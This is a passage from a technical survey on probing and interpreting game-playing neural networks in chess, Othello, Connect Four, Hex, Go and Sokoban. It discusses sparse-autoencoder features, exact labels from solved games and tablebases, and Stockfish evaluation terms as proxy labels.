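Later work has used the scores mainly to compare and choose methods. Results in the original paper support this use. Autoencoders with 8,192 features did no better than ones with 4,096 on the older, label-free measures, but did better on coverage and reconstruction. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) adopted the chess coverage score. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of the chess network Maia-2, used 93 labelled chess concepts to choose its autoencoders, because an autoencoder can reproduce activations accurately without learning recognisable chess features.

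It is less clear how well the scores distinguish between designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no significant difference between its new design and four older ones. In *From States to Dynamics*, by contrast, Othello reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938 across eight designs with similar numbers of active features. Those eight included more unusual designs, and some came from different training runs, so design alone doesn't explain the range.

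### Rules and ratings for a grandmaster-level network

Karvonen and colleagues wrote their list first and then looked for matching features. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, started with the features. They looked at the squares where a feature was most active, guessed what it meant, and wrote a rule to test the guess. They studied BT4, a version of Leela Chess Zero that plays at grandmaster level without search.

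The features came from transcoders rather than ordinary autoencoders. A transcoder takes the input of one processing step in the network and predicts the step's output through a sparse list of features, so its features describe what the step computes. A related method produced features for the attention steps, which pass information between squares. Each method gave 16,384 features in each of 15 layers.

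A feature counted as "on" at a square if its activation exceeded 10 per cent of its maximum. Precision was the share of "on" squares that fitted the rule, and recall was the share of fitting squares where the feature was on. One first-layer feature marked the opponent's knights with 100 per cent precision and recall, but BT4's input already includes the pieces, so the input alone would score as well. A more interesting feature marked squares that the player's own bishop could reach, with 98.7 per cent precision and 85.8 per cent recall. A feature for squares where the opponent's queen threatened immediate mate had 67 per cent precision and only 10 per cent recall.

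Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to feature splitting, where the network makes finer distinctions than the rule. The mate feature might respond to only some kinds of mating threat. That is plausible, but it means the description is too broad, and precision doesn't measure that. The rule "this is a square on the board" would have 100 per cent precision for every feature. One feature has 100 per cent precision for the rule "this square is the same colour as the player's king's square", but half the board fits that rule and the feature is on at 8.6 per cent of those squares, so it probably represents something narrower. For a rare pattern such as a mating threat, 67 per cent precision is stronger evidence, because few squares would fit the rule by chance.

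Three chess players also rated features from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. Two had Elo ratings above 2000 and the third above 1000. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 for how consistent their activations looked, compared with 3.73 for attention features and 2.05 for the network's individual neurons. For complexity, attention features averaged 2.54, transcoder features 2.25 and neurons 1.45.

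Players can rate a feature that nobody knows how to turn into a program, and their ratings of neurons serve as a baseline. But a player who looks only at positions where a feature is on can't see the positions where it should have been on and wasn't, so the mate feature could look perfectly consistent despite its 10 per cent recall. Players may also agree on a pattern that isn't the one the network uses. Checking features against the rules exposes both kinds of error, but Lin and colleagues present such checks for only 21 selected features out of about 490,000, so the results show little about how many features have a clear meaning.

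Researchers can also test a rule by intervening on the network's activations. In one position, White can give mate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. Lin and colleagues identified a feature that seems to mark squares an opposing rook defends along its row. The feature was active at g7 but not at h7. When they copied its activation from g7 to h7, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75 to 9.32 per cent, as expected if the network now treated the pawn as defended.

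### Features that match nothing on the list

The main objection to all these scores is that they depend on a list of board facts that somebody has to write. A feature that matches nothing on the list may be meaningless, or it may represent a real concept that the list lacks.

Karvonen and colleagues found a feature that was active when a knight was on e2 or e7. Checked against a list of facts about single squares, the feature seems to mix two unrelated things. They suggest that it represents an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square from the opponent's back rank, which is e2 when Black is to move and e7 when White is. This concept is simple only when the board is described from the point of view of the player to move.

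A high score can also mislead. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, looked for OthelloGPT features that detect stable discs, which cannot be flipped for the rest of the game. The highest single-square scores were for corners, with AUROCs of about 0.95. A disc in a corner is always stable, so a feature that only detects whether the corner is occupied would score just as well. Du and colleagues warn that "stability" may be a mixture of simpler edge and corner features, and their results varied between training runs. As described, their program for identifying stable discs also mislabels some discs. It counts an edge disc next to a stable disc as stable whatever the colours, but a black disc beside a white corner can still be flipped from its other side.

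Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tested the objection more directly with a much longer list of about 700 yes-or-no facts. For a network trained on 6×6 Othello, Zhang used decision trees to combine these facts and predict when each feature is on. A tree can find rules such as "nobody has played on square 16 or square 17". In the first layer, 35.8 per cent of autoencoder features had a tree with an F1 above 0.99, but in the sixth and last layer only 6.8 per cent did. Many of the best matches in the early layers are with facts about which moves have been played, which are already in the input.

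Zhang also tried random forests, which combine 100 trees, to find out whether single trees were too simple or the list of board facts was incomplete. If a forest succeeds where a single tree fails, the list contains the right facts but the rule is complicated. This happened for only 7.7 per cent of autoencoder features. For 20 per cent, neither method reached an F1 of 0.9, and Zhang concludes that the list lacks the facts needed to describe them. The true share could be larger, because single trees reach 0.9 for only about half of the features in the layer-by-layer results.

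The trees that succeed may look better than they are, because Zhang sampled equal numbers of positions with each feature on and off. A tree that is wrong on 1 per cent of each kind gets an F1 of 0.99 on such a sample. But if the feature is on in only 1 of every 100 positions, among 10,000 positions the tree correctly picks 99 and wrongly picks another 99.

A feature that doesn't match anything on the list may still be meaningful, and Zhang's work gives some reason to think that many unmatched features matter. Zhang removed transcoder features from each layer, starting with the least active, and stopped just before the network's accuracy on legal moves fell. In the last layer, 800 features remained, and only 494 of them had a tree with an F1 above 0.9. Some of the other 306 may have been active too rarely for Zhang to fit a tree, and some may have been dispensable, since Zhang didn't test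 each feature separately. Switching off an unmatched feature and seeing which moves change would be more informative, but Zhang ran this test only on features that already had a rule. In one game, for example, switching off the feature for "nobody has played on square 16" cut the probability of that move by more than 90 per cent on all 14 turns when it was legal.

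## Using solved games and endgame tablebases as exact value labels

For agents that receive the board as input, a probe needs a harder target than where the pieces are. One option is the position's value under perfect play, which depends on every way the game could continue and is known exactly for solved games.

Let *p* be a position and *p·m* the position after move *m*. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, defines the value *V* from the point of view of the player about to move:

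*V*(*p*) = the result of the game, if it is over

*V*(*p*) = the highest −*V*(*p·m*) over all legal moves *m*, otherwise

The minus sign is needed because the opponent moves next, and a good position for the opponent is bad for the player who just moved. Backward induction computes these values by starting from finished games. In Nim, for example, players take turns removing one or more counters from a single pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. An empty table is therefore lost for the player to move. A single pile is won, because the player can take all of it. Two piles of one counter each are lost, because every move leaves the opponent a single pile.

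Nim also has a shortcut. With the pile sizes written in binary, a position is lost for the player to move exactly when every column contains an even number of ones. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) compared this rule with backward induction on all 512 positions with three piles of up to seven counters, and the two always agreed. The player to move wins 448 of these positions, so a probe that always answered "win" would be right 87.5 per cent of the time. Even with exact labels, a probe's accuracy therefore needs to be compared with that baseline.

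### What "solved" covers

Only some solved games provide a label for any position a researcher might pick. Takizawa distinguishes four degrees:

- Ultra-weakly solved: the result from the starting position is known, but perhaps no strategy. In Hex, if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts. So the first player must have a win, but the argument gives no hint of how to play.
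- Weakly solved: there is also a strategy that achieves this result from the start. The proof that Othello is a draw is of this kind.
- Semi-strongly solved: values are known for every position that can arise when at least one player plays perfectly.
- Strongly solved: values are known for every position that can arise at all, as in Connect Four.

Semi-strong solutions take much less computation and storage than strong ones. In Connect Four, Takizawa's semi-strong region is 9,074 times smaller than a published strong solution. In 6×6 Othello, Takizawa completed a semi-strong solution, while an attempt to list every position ran out of storage after more than 4 × 10¹² positions. But the semi-strong region leaves out positions that arise only after both players have made a mistake, and imperfect agents often reach such positions when playing against themselves. Labels for those games have to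 come from a strong solution or from a solver fast enough to solve each position on request.

### What a tablebase stores

A chess tablebase is a strong solution for a given set of pieces, built by working backwards from every checkmate. Garrido Merchán built one for king and rook against king. It covers 175,168 legal positions with the rook's side to move and 223,944 with the lone king to move, and mate takes at most 16 moves. The position counts match an independent public computation, and the 16-move maximum matches the one in a 1970 doctoral thesis.

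This small table shows how an exact label can be useless. The rook's side wins all 175,168 positions in which it is to move, so a win/draw/loss probe could score 100 per cent on them by always giving the same answer. With the lone king to move, about 10 per cent of positions are draws, but looking one move ahead is enough to identify them, because the king is either in stalemate or can take the rook for free. Distance to mate is a better target because it runs from 1 to 16 and depends on the relative positions of the three pieces.

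The standard tables for up to seven pieces store the result under the 50-move rule and the distance to "zeroing", according to python-chess' *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*. The rule lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, and zeroing means making such a move, which resets the count. If the winning side's best move is to take a pawn, the distance to zeroing is 1, even if mate is another 30 moves away. A probe trained on this number would learn how soon the next capture or pawn move comes, not how close the win is. The tables also round some distances and leave out positions where castling is still possible.

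The partial eight-piece tables cover only a tiny share of legal positions, but Lichess found that they include about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach in practice. They are therefore more useful for labelling positions from real games than random positions.

### A worked example in Connect Four

Pascal Pons's Connect Four solver gives every position a score that is positive if the player to move can win, negative if the opponent can, and zero for a draw. Pons's *Rules of the Game* misleadingly describes the size of the score as the number of moves before the end of the game. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) gives the formula. If there are *m* discs on the board, a move that wins immediately scores (43 − *m*)/2. Any other move scores the negative of the score of the position it leads to, and a position's score is that of its best move.

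This formula gives a fraction whenever *m* is even, and Kong and colleagues don't mention rounding. The source code of another solver with the same kind of score, docs.rs' *connect-four-solver 0.2.4*, settles the matter. There, a score of 1 means that the player wins with their last disc, 2 means with their second-to-last, and so on. With 40 discs on the board, the first player has one disc left, and the formula gives 1.5. The correct score is 1, so one has to round down:

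score of an immediate win = ⌊(43 − *m*)/2⌋

Since each player has 21 discs, this equals 22 minus the number of discs the winner has used, including the winning one.

If the columns are numbered 1 to 7 and the players choose columns 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, the first player has three discs in a row at the bottom and can win in column 2 or 6. With *m* = 6, the score is ⌊37/2⌋ = 18, which is also 22 − 4 because the first player wins with their fourth disc.

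One move earlier, the second player was to move and could block at most one of the two open columns, 2 and 6. Every move therefore led to a position worth 18 to the first player, so the score was −18. One move before that, the first player had two discs in a row and could make an open three by playing column 2 or column 5, so the score was 18.

| Discs on the board | Score | Result for player to move | Discs the winner still needs | Best columns |
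|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | Win | 2 | 2 and 5 |
| 5 | −18 | Loss | 1 | All seven |
| 6 | 18 | Win | 1 | 2 and 6 |

The table's last three columns give three probe labels. The result is the sign of the score. The number of discs the winner still needs is 22 minus the size of the score, minus the winner's discs already on the board. The best moves are the board columns that achieve the position's score. When there are several, as in all three rows, labeling only one move as correct would be wrong.

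The raw score is a poor label for how close a win is. It can be 18 whether the first player needs one more disc or two, and an immediate win with 40 discs on the board scores only 1. Because the highest possible score falls as the board fills up, a probe could predict part of the score by counting discs. The number of discs still needed is harder to predict this way, and comparing only positions with the same number of discs removes the problem. *John's Connect Four Playground* (Tromp) provides a ready-made set of 67,557 positions, all with eight discs on the board.

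The labels also change sign every turn, because they give the position's value for the player to move. In OthelloGPT, linear probes could recover whether a disc belonged to the player to move, but not whether it was black or white. A probe for "the first player wins" might fail in the same way on a network that encodes "the player to move wins", so both labels are worth trying.

### Comparing an agent's play with perfect play

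Researchers have mostly used solvers to check agents' moves. Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and compared 60 complete games with Pons's solver. Each agent had learned by playing itself, with a network guiding a search through future positions. The agents chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5 per cent of the time, but every game contained at least one mistake, and on average the first came within the first two moves. On 56 positions reached by random moves, the agents matched the solver only 59 per cent of the time. Pons's solver scores a fast win above a slow one, but AlphaZero's training doesn't reward faster wins, so in some of these mismatches the agent may have chosen a slower win rather than given up a win.

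More important for probing, the player to move won 117 (14 per cent) of the 814 positions from these games that were lost according to the solver, because the opponent missed the win. AlphaZero trains its value output on the results of its own games. If its training games were similar, the network learned from many lost positions labelled as wins. Its value estimate could then predict the results of its own games well and still disagree with the solver.

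Kong and colleagues also trained agents partly on the solver's best moves. This raised the match rate in Connect Four to 84.9 per cent and delayed the first mistake, but the agents still played no perfect games. The effect was larger in Chomp, where players take turns biting squares out of a grid. Each bite removes the chosen square and everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. On a 10×11 grid, ordinary agents matched perfect play on 47 per cent of moves, while agents with the extra training played all 60 games perfectly. However, the improved agents chose a best move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves, so the games from the normal starting position had tested only the part of Chomp that these agents played well.

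*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* separates three measurements for Connect Four and 7×7 Hex:

- Value error is the average gap between the network's value estimate and the exact value.
- Regret is the exact value lost by a move. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, turning a win into a draw has a regret of 1.
- Error rate is the share of games against a perfect opponent in which the agent does worse than its starting position allows.

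A network whose value estimates were all too high by the same amount would have a large value error but no regret, because it would still rank the moves correctly. The study compared AlphaZero with a simpler method that updates each position's value from the positions one move later and uses no tree search in training. The simpler method learned more accurate values, but its play was only competitive with that of the search-based agents.

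Even within a single endgame, the conclusion depends on what is measured. Garrido Merchán had a language model write the weights of a network for king and rook against king directly, without training the network. The network chose a legal move in all 175,168 positions and delivered mate in 84.9 per cent of the positions where mate in one was possible. But only 7 per cent of its moves brought mate closer, and it won 0.57 per cent of full games against an opponent that always chose the most awkward reply. A researcher who tested only legality and mate in one would have thought this network understood the ending.

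The same author's Nim network could be useful for checking probes. It computes the binary rule in known units and plays perfectly. A probing method that couldn't find the rule in this network would be unlikely to find it in a trained one.

### What a probe for exact values would need

The scores above all measure a network's outputs. To test whether a chess network encodes the true result of an endgame, one would train a probe to predict tablebase labels from the network's activations. The probe's accuracy would mean little unless the positions were chosen carefully.

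A test of whether a probe reads exact values from a network should keep easy clues, such as material, constant. Across all endings, an extra queen predicts the result very well, so the positions should have the same pieces and the same side to move, with similar numbers of wins and draws. King and pawn against king would suit this better than king and rook against king, because in the pawn ending moving one king by a single square often turns a win into a draw. Mirror images of a position should go into the same set, either training or test, or the probe may be tested on positions it has in effect already seen. The same probe should also be run on the raw board and on an untrained network for comparison.

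A harder problem is that the network already outputs an estimate of each position's value. Activations near the end of the network must contain this estimate, so a probe can match the tablebase fairly well just by reading it. The informative positions are those where the estimate is wrong. Suppose the network's value output rates 1,000 drawn endings as wins. If a probe trained on other positions classifies most of them as draws, the network encodes information about the true result that its value output doesn't use. If the probe also classifies them as wins, it has probably learned to read the network's estimate, and its agreement with the tablebase elsewhere shows only that the estimate is usually right.

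To test whether the network uses the information, one could then push the activations along the probe's "draw" direction in won positions. If it does, the value estimate should fall, and the policy should change in a way one can check against the tablebase, for example by no longer preferring moves that keep the win over moves that throw it away.

### Hex concepts that decide the game

Researchers can also test an agent's activations and play for concepts whose consequences follow from the game's rules. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* for AlphaZero agents that play Hex on a 9×9 board. The simplest of their nine concepts is the bridge, two stones of the same colour that aren't touching but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent plays in one of these cells, the player can connect the stones by taking the other, so the opponent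 can't prevent the connection.

Six more concepts concern connections. Three are larger patterns in the middle of the board, and one guarantees a connection to an edge. The other two involve ladders, where one player advances along an edge while the other blocks every step. In a "bottleneck" the defender holds out, and in an "escape" a stone further along lets the attacker break through. The last two concepts are cells that nobody should fill. A dead cell can't affect the result, whatever colour fills it. A captured cell effectively belongs to one player already, because that player can answer any intrusion by making the intruding stone dead.

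For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards. They put the pattern in different places on an empty board and added random enemy stones. For the boards without the concept, they kept the same numbers of stones but scattered those that had formed the pattern. They then trained a linear probe on each layer of the network to tell the two kinds apart.

The control follows Hewitt and Liang's idea of selectivity, but scrambles the board instead of the labels. Each cell moves to a random location, which is the same on every board. The scrambled board contains the same information, but neighbouring cells are no longer neighbours, so anything the network has learned about Hex connections no longer helps.

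Selectivity was high for most concepts when the pattern was connected to the board's edges, so that using it would win the game, and slightly lower when it wasn't. The connected versions were easiest to read in the last layers and the unconnected ones in the middle layers. Ladders had low selectivity because they occur along the edges and so have few possible arrangements, which a probe can recognise even on scrambled boards. Dead and captured cells also scored lower, which could be partly due to the labels. It is hard in general to work out whether a cell is dead, and the researchers used only a few known patterns, so a board without these patterns could still contain a dead cell.

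Lovering and colleagues found that the network had also learned which cells are neighbours, although this information was not built in. In the first layer, each cell has its own list of weights. By about three-quarters of the way through training, the most similar lists belonged almost exclusively to neighbouring cells.

The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept, built so that an agent that misses the concept loses the game. In the bridge test, a bridge spans the only gap in Black's chain across the board, and White's chain is complete except for the same gap. White plays in one of the bridge's two empty cells, and Black must reply in the other or lose. By the end of training, the agent passed these tests for all seven connection concepts.

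The agent did worse on dead and captured cells, still making pointless moves in 25 per cent of the tests. But these tests don't penalise failure, because an agent that is already winning can waste a move and still win, and AlphaZero gets no reward for winning sooner. In one position where Black had a certain win, the agent took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 games. Pass rates for the connection concepts also fell when Lovering and colleagues removed White's threat to win. So in the 25 per cent of tests it failed, the agent may have known the concept but had no reason to avoid wasting a move. Tests of what an agent can do should therefore penalise wrong moves.

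An agent could also pass the tests without recognising bridges. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that on every board, the right move stops an opponent who is about to complete a winning chain. An agent could therefore pass by always blocking such chains. They reply that pass rates differed between concepts, but admit that the differences were small. The search can also find the right reply by looking a move or two ahead. The full agent with search began to pass earlier in training than the network did on its own, and behaviour improved before the probes did. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search finds a concept first and the network then learns it by imitating the search.

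The order of these improvements doesn't show that the network uses what the probes detect. Lovering and colleagues didn't check whether the agent failed on the same boards as the probe, and they didn't intervene on the activations. One could use the existing boards to test this by removing the bridge direction from the activations and checking whether the network alone stops giving the saving reply while still replying correctly to other threats.

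### Ladders and safe groups in Go

Nobody has solved 19×19 Go, but some local questions in it have exact answers. In a Go ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture some stones, and each escape allows another threat. This continues across the board until the stones reach the edge and are captured, or connect to a friendly stone and escape. A program can determine the outcome by playing through the forced moves. Benson's algorithm can also prove that many groups are "pass-alive", which means that the opponent couldn't capture them even with unlimited moves in a row.

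Ladder status and pass-alive areas would be attractive probe targets, but the strong open-source Go program KataGo receives both as input. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) lists 18 input grids that describe the board. Three mark stones that a ladder can capture now or could have captured one or two turns ago, one marks moves that capture stones in a ladder, and two mark each player's pass-alive areas. A probe that decodes any of these from KataGo's activations may be reading a copy of the input. One way to test this would be to change the ladder grid while leaving the stones alone, and see whether the probe's output changes.

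A network that has to work out ladders for itself would be a better subject. Wu trained one for about two days without the Go-specific inputs and without two minor rules about passing. The full version needed only about two-thirds as much training to reach the same strength. AlphaZero also lacks such inputs, and Lovering and colleagues cite a finding that ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of it, only partly mastered ladders. In a network like that, a ladder probe could help show whether mistakes come from misjudging the ladder or from failing to act on a correct judgement.

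## Using chess-engine evaluation terms when no exact label exists

Tablebases don't label concepts such as king safety or mobility, so researchers usually use proxy labels from the formulas in traditional chess engines.

Engines need these formulas because they can't search to the end of most games. They look some number of moves ahead, stop, and score the positions they have reached. Up to version 11, Stockfish did this entirely with a handcrafted formula, according to *Chess AI* (2021). Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, write the formula as a sum of 13 terms:

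evaluation(*s*) = *c*₁(*s*) + *c*₂(*s*) + … + *c*₁₃(*s*)

Material is the total value of the pieces. Mobility depends on how many squares they can move to, and space on how much of the centre is secure. Threats covers attacks on weak enemy pieces, and king safety covers attackers near the king, the pawns sheltering it and several other things. Each term is in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) and already includes its weight. Stockfish calculates a middlegame and an endgame value for each term and blends them according to how much material is left. A term worth 40 in the middlegame and 10 in the endgame would count as 25 in a position halfway between.

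Programmers adjust these numbers to make the engine win more games, not to measure a concept accurately. The total can also be badly wrong. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) describes a 2008 game in which the engine Rybka had more material than the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, but the position was blocked and the extra material didn't help. Rybka avoided a draw by repetition and eventually lost.

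### One bishop, three mobility counts

Suppose White has a king on g1, a bishop on e4 and a pawn on g2, and Black has a king on g8 and pawns on e6 and f7. Three published descriptions of Stockfish's mobility term give different counts for the bishop:

- McGrath and colleagues describe the term as depending on the number of squares attacked. The bishop attacks 12, including g2, where it protects its own pawn.
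- *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), which uses ten Stockfish terms to describe chess positions, refers to the number of legal squares. The bishop can't move to g2, so this gives 11.
- *Giraffe* (2015) explains that Stockfish leaves out squares controlled by less valuable enemy pieces. Black's pawns control d5, f5 and g6, so this gives 8.

If each square earned 5 centipawns, the bishop's mobility would be worth 60, 55 or 40 centipawns, depending on whether the count was 12, 11 or 8 squares. Some of these differences may come from loose descriptions of the same code, but two engine versions that really counted in these ways would differ by the same amounts. Neither would be wrong, since chess has no official definition of mobility. A network that perfectly encoded the count of 8 would still look inaccurate to a researcher whose labels came from the engine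 that counts 12.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of engine is arbitrary. They used Stockfish 8, an old version, so they could relate their results to an earlier book that compared its play with AlphaZero's.

### Following AlphaZero through training

AlphaZero trained without human games or engine formulas. McGrath and colleagues took 93 labels from Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 of their own, mostly for specific facts such as whether a player has a pinned knight. They calculated the labels for positions from 100,000 human games, using 100,000 positions to train most of the probes and 30,000 to test them.

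The network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. For each label *c*, the probe predicts *w* · *z* + *b* from a layer's activations *z*. Training minimises

average of (*w* · *z* + *b* − *c*)² + λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*b*|)

The second part penalises large weights and pushes most weights to zero, so the probe relies on only a few activations. McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every layer at many points in a million-step training run. They scored the numerical labels by *r*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always gives the average. An *r*² of 0.75 means that the squared errors are a quarter of those from guessing the average. For yes-or-no labels, they rescaled accuracy so that 50 per cent counts as 0.

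As controls, McGrath and colleagues ran the same regression on the raw board, on AlphaZero's activations before training, and with random numbers as labels. The random labels gave scores of zero everywhere. They also repeated the analysis on a second training run and got very similar results.

Many labels began to fit better at around 32,000 steps. With depth, the scores typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off, but there were exceptions:

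| Label | Result |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Very low until 16,000 steps; above 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps onwards |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | Accuracy keeps rising through the whole network |
| Threats and imbalance (a bonus for certain combinations of pieces) | Peak in an early layer, then drop sharply in well-trained networks |
| Number of pawns on the same colour squares as the player's only bishop | Low even at its best |

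McGrath and colleagues also tested which terms predict AlphaZero's value output, *v*. They fitted *v* ≈ tanh(*w* · *c* + *b*), where *c* is a list of six Stockfish terms on a common scale and *w* holds their weights. In the 2022 journal version, material and space were the first to have weights clearly different from zero, at 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and became much more important from 32,000 onwards. In the 2021 version, space emerged late, so the exact order is less certain than the general pattern. With only piece counts as inputs, the weights approached the conventional values of the pieces after 128,000 steps.

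### Scores that may come from counting pieces

The raw-board control is weaker than it looks. AlphaZero's input includes a grid for each kind of piece, with a 1 on every square where such a piece stands. The difference in material is an exact weighted sum of these inputs, in which, for example, each of the player's queens counts +9 and each of the opponent's counts −9. A linear probe with no penalty on its weights would therefore reach an *r*² of 1 on the raw board. But McGrath and colleagues' probe could predict the difference only after AlphaZero was trained, because the penalty discouraged the use of the roughly 600 input weights required. So an improvement over the raw board may only mean that the network has gathered scattered information into fewer activations.

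This affects the most striking result, the 0.75 for Stockfish's total score, because the total includes material. None of the controls measures how well piece counts alone would predict that score. If piece counts reached 0.6, then in Garg's terms the floor would be 0.6 and the probe would recover (0.75 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or about 38 per cent of the headroom. As with tablebase labels, the probe might also be reading AlphaZero's own value estimate. A better test for a term like king safety would therefore compare positions with the same pieces and a similar value output.

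### Positions where the label is worse than the network

A proxy label can also make a network look worse than it is. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05 per cent of test positions where the total-score probe differed most from Stockfish's formula. In 12 of these, the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish's, and White could take Black's queen in all 12.

McGrath and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how the two programs search. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its formula doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. In these positions the formula is a poor label for who is winning, and the probe's "errors" are evidence that the network looks at least a move ahead. Twelve positions out of 30,000 are not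 many, but this was the first combination of label, layer and training step that the researchers examined this way.

Stockfish's threats term is harder to interpret. As AlphaZero became stronger, a probe on its activations predicted the term more accurately at first, then less accurately. The network may have learned to value threats differently from Stockfish, or it may use the information early and then discard it. The decline may also come from a limitation of the probe. If AlphaZero represents a threatened queen by an activation on the queen's square, a penalised probe may keep only the weights for squares where this happens often and miss the rest.

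When probes fit a vague term like Stockfish's threats score poorly, testing exact parts of the term can help explain why. Probes of AlphaZero did well on whether a player can capture the enemy queen and whether the opponent threatens mate, both of which follow from the rules. AlphaZero is therefore unlikely to be simply failing to detect threats. The poor fit probably has more to do with how Stockfish adds threats up, or with how the network stores them. Another option is to replace Stockfish's formulas with labels from human experts, as *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) does.

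### Engine terms in Stockfish and Leela

Since version 12, Stockfish has had a small neural network that can evaluate positions in place of the handcrafted formula. Pálsson and Björnsson compared the two by approximating each evaluation as a weighted sum of simpler concepts and using Shapley values to estimate how much each concept contributes. A Shapley value averages what a concept adds over all possible combinations of the others. The handcrafted evaluation is a useful check on this method because its terms are known to add up exactly to the total.

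They found that Stockfish's network can detect certain threats without searching. Summarising the study in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) add that the network emphasises dynamic concepts and evaluates king safety differently from Stockfish's handcrafted formula. These differences are more informative than the similarities because, according to *Chess AI*, Stockfish's programmers trained the network to predict the formula's score after a moderately deep search, so some agreement is built in. AlphaZero had no such training, so its agreement with Stockfish's terms is more interesting.

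Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used Stockfish 8's terms on Leela Chess Zero without training probes for them. They passed each layer's activations directly to the part of the network that outputs moves, which gave a set of move probabilities for each layer. They then calculated how much each legal move *m* would change a term *c*, and took the average weighted by the layer's probabilities *p*:

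Δ*c* = Σ *p*(*m*) × [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(before *m*)]

Suppose a layer gives a probability of 0.8 to a move that improves king safety by 30 centipawns and 0.2 to one that worsens it by 50. Then Δ*c* is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 50 = 14 centipawns. The preferred moves in early and middle layers tended to create threats and expose the opponent's king, while those in later layers did more to protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Steering the network against these safety preferences changed which chess puzzles it solved.

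This method measures the moves themselves, which avoids the risk that a probe computes the concept instead of reading it from the network. But a layer can favour moves that happen to improve king safety without representing king safety. The formula also scores the position immediately after the move, so it may not account for a piece that the opponent can take next. Sandmann and colleagues describe the terms as proxies and think the network probably has features that don't match them neatly.

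### A good fit is weak evidence of use

Even with perfect labels, a probe's accuracy is an unreliable guide to how much a concept matters to a network. Pálsson and Björnsson tested this by training versions of Stockfish's network on data that left out every position with a certain property. The properties included only one side having a pair of bishops, and exactly five pawns standing on dark squares, which they chose because it should be irrelevant. They had the networks play games to measure how much each omission weakened them, and compared this with the accuracy of three kinds of probe.

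They concluded that the accuracy of linear probes is a somewhat unreliable sign of a concept's importance, and that more complex probes can help. Pálsson's 2024 thesis on explaining game-playing agents, *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, describes the correlation between probing results and importance as only moderate. Bad labels can't explain this, since the properties are exact facts about the pieces on the board. But the measure of importance is also flawed, because leaving out every position with unequal bishops removes whatever else the network could have learned from those positions.

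McGrath and colleagues' regression on the value output doesn't show that AlphaZero uses Stockfish's terms either. It predicts AlphaZero's evaluation from terms that Stockfish calculated from the board, so it would give the same weights whether or not AlphaZero computes those terms internally. They recognise that their results are correlations. They argue that intervening is difficult because chess concepts are entangled and because changing the activations directly may push the network into states it never normally reaches.

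### Does agreement across many terms help?

The best defence of using Stockfish's evaluation terms as labels is based on how probe scores change during training, rather than on any single score. The labels, positions and kind of probe stay the same throughout, so a change in score must come from a change in AlphaZero's activations. A flaw in Stockfish's formula can keep a score below 1, but it can't by itself explain why many scores start to rise at around 32,000 steps.

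Some independent evidence also supports the order in which AlphaZero learned. Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied 100 games between each pair of successive versions from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps. He thought the main improvement up to 32,000 steps was in judging material, and that king safety stood out after that. This roughly matches the order in the regression on the value output.

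AlphaZero also adopted standard openings between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, when many of the scores were rising. This is weaker support, because almost everything about its play was improving then. The comparison with human history doesn't validate the labels either, because the two changed in opposite directions. Recorded human games overwhelmingly favored one first move at the start and became more varied, whereas AlphaZero began with all first moves about equally likely and came to favor fewer.

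Stockfish's 93 labels provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 12 terms and their total, with separate values for different sides and phases of the game. Many of them also depend on who is winning, so a network that became better at predicting the winner could fit many labels better at once. But mate threats become easier to read with depth while imbalance becomes harder, which suggests that the probes detect more than who is ahead.

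Researchers could also use disagreements between formulas. In the bishop example, they could train a probe on the network's activations for each of the three mobility counts and test the probes on positions where the counts differ most. If the probe for the count of 8 did much better than the probe for the count of 12, even after comparison with probes trained on the raw board, that would suggest that the network's representation of where a bishop can go depends on enemy pawns.

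## Testing whether a Sokoban agent represents a plan

Sokoban is a good test for planning because every push has only one result and many pushes can't be undone. A program can play out any series of moves to check whether it solves the level. An agent that pushes each box towards the nearest target without looking further will often get a box stuck. Solving difficult levels therefore suggests that an agent looks ahead, though it may instead have learned good rules of thumb about which pushes are dangerous.

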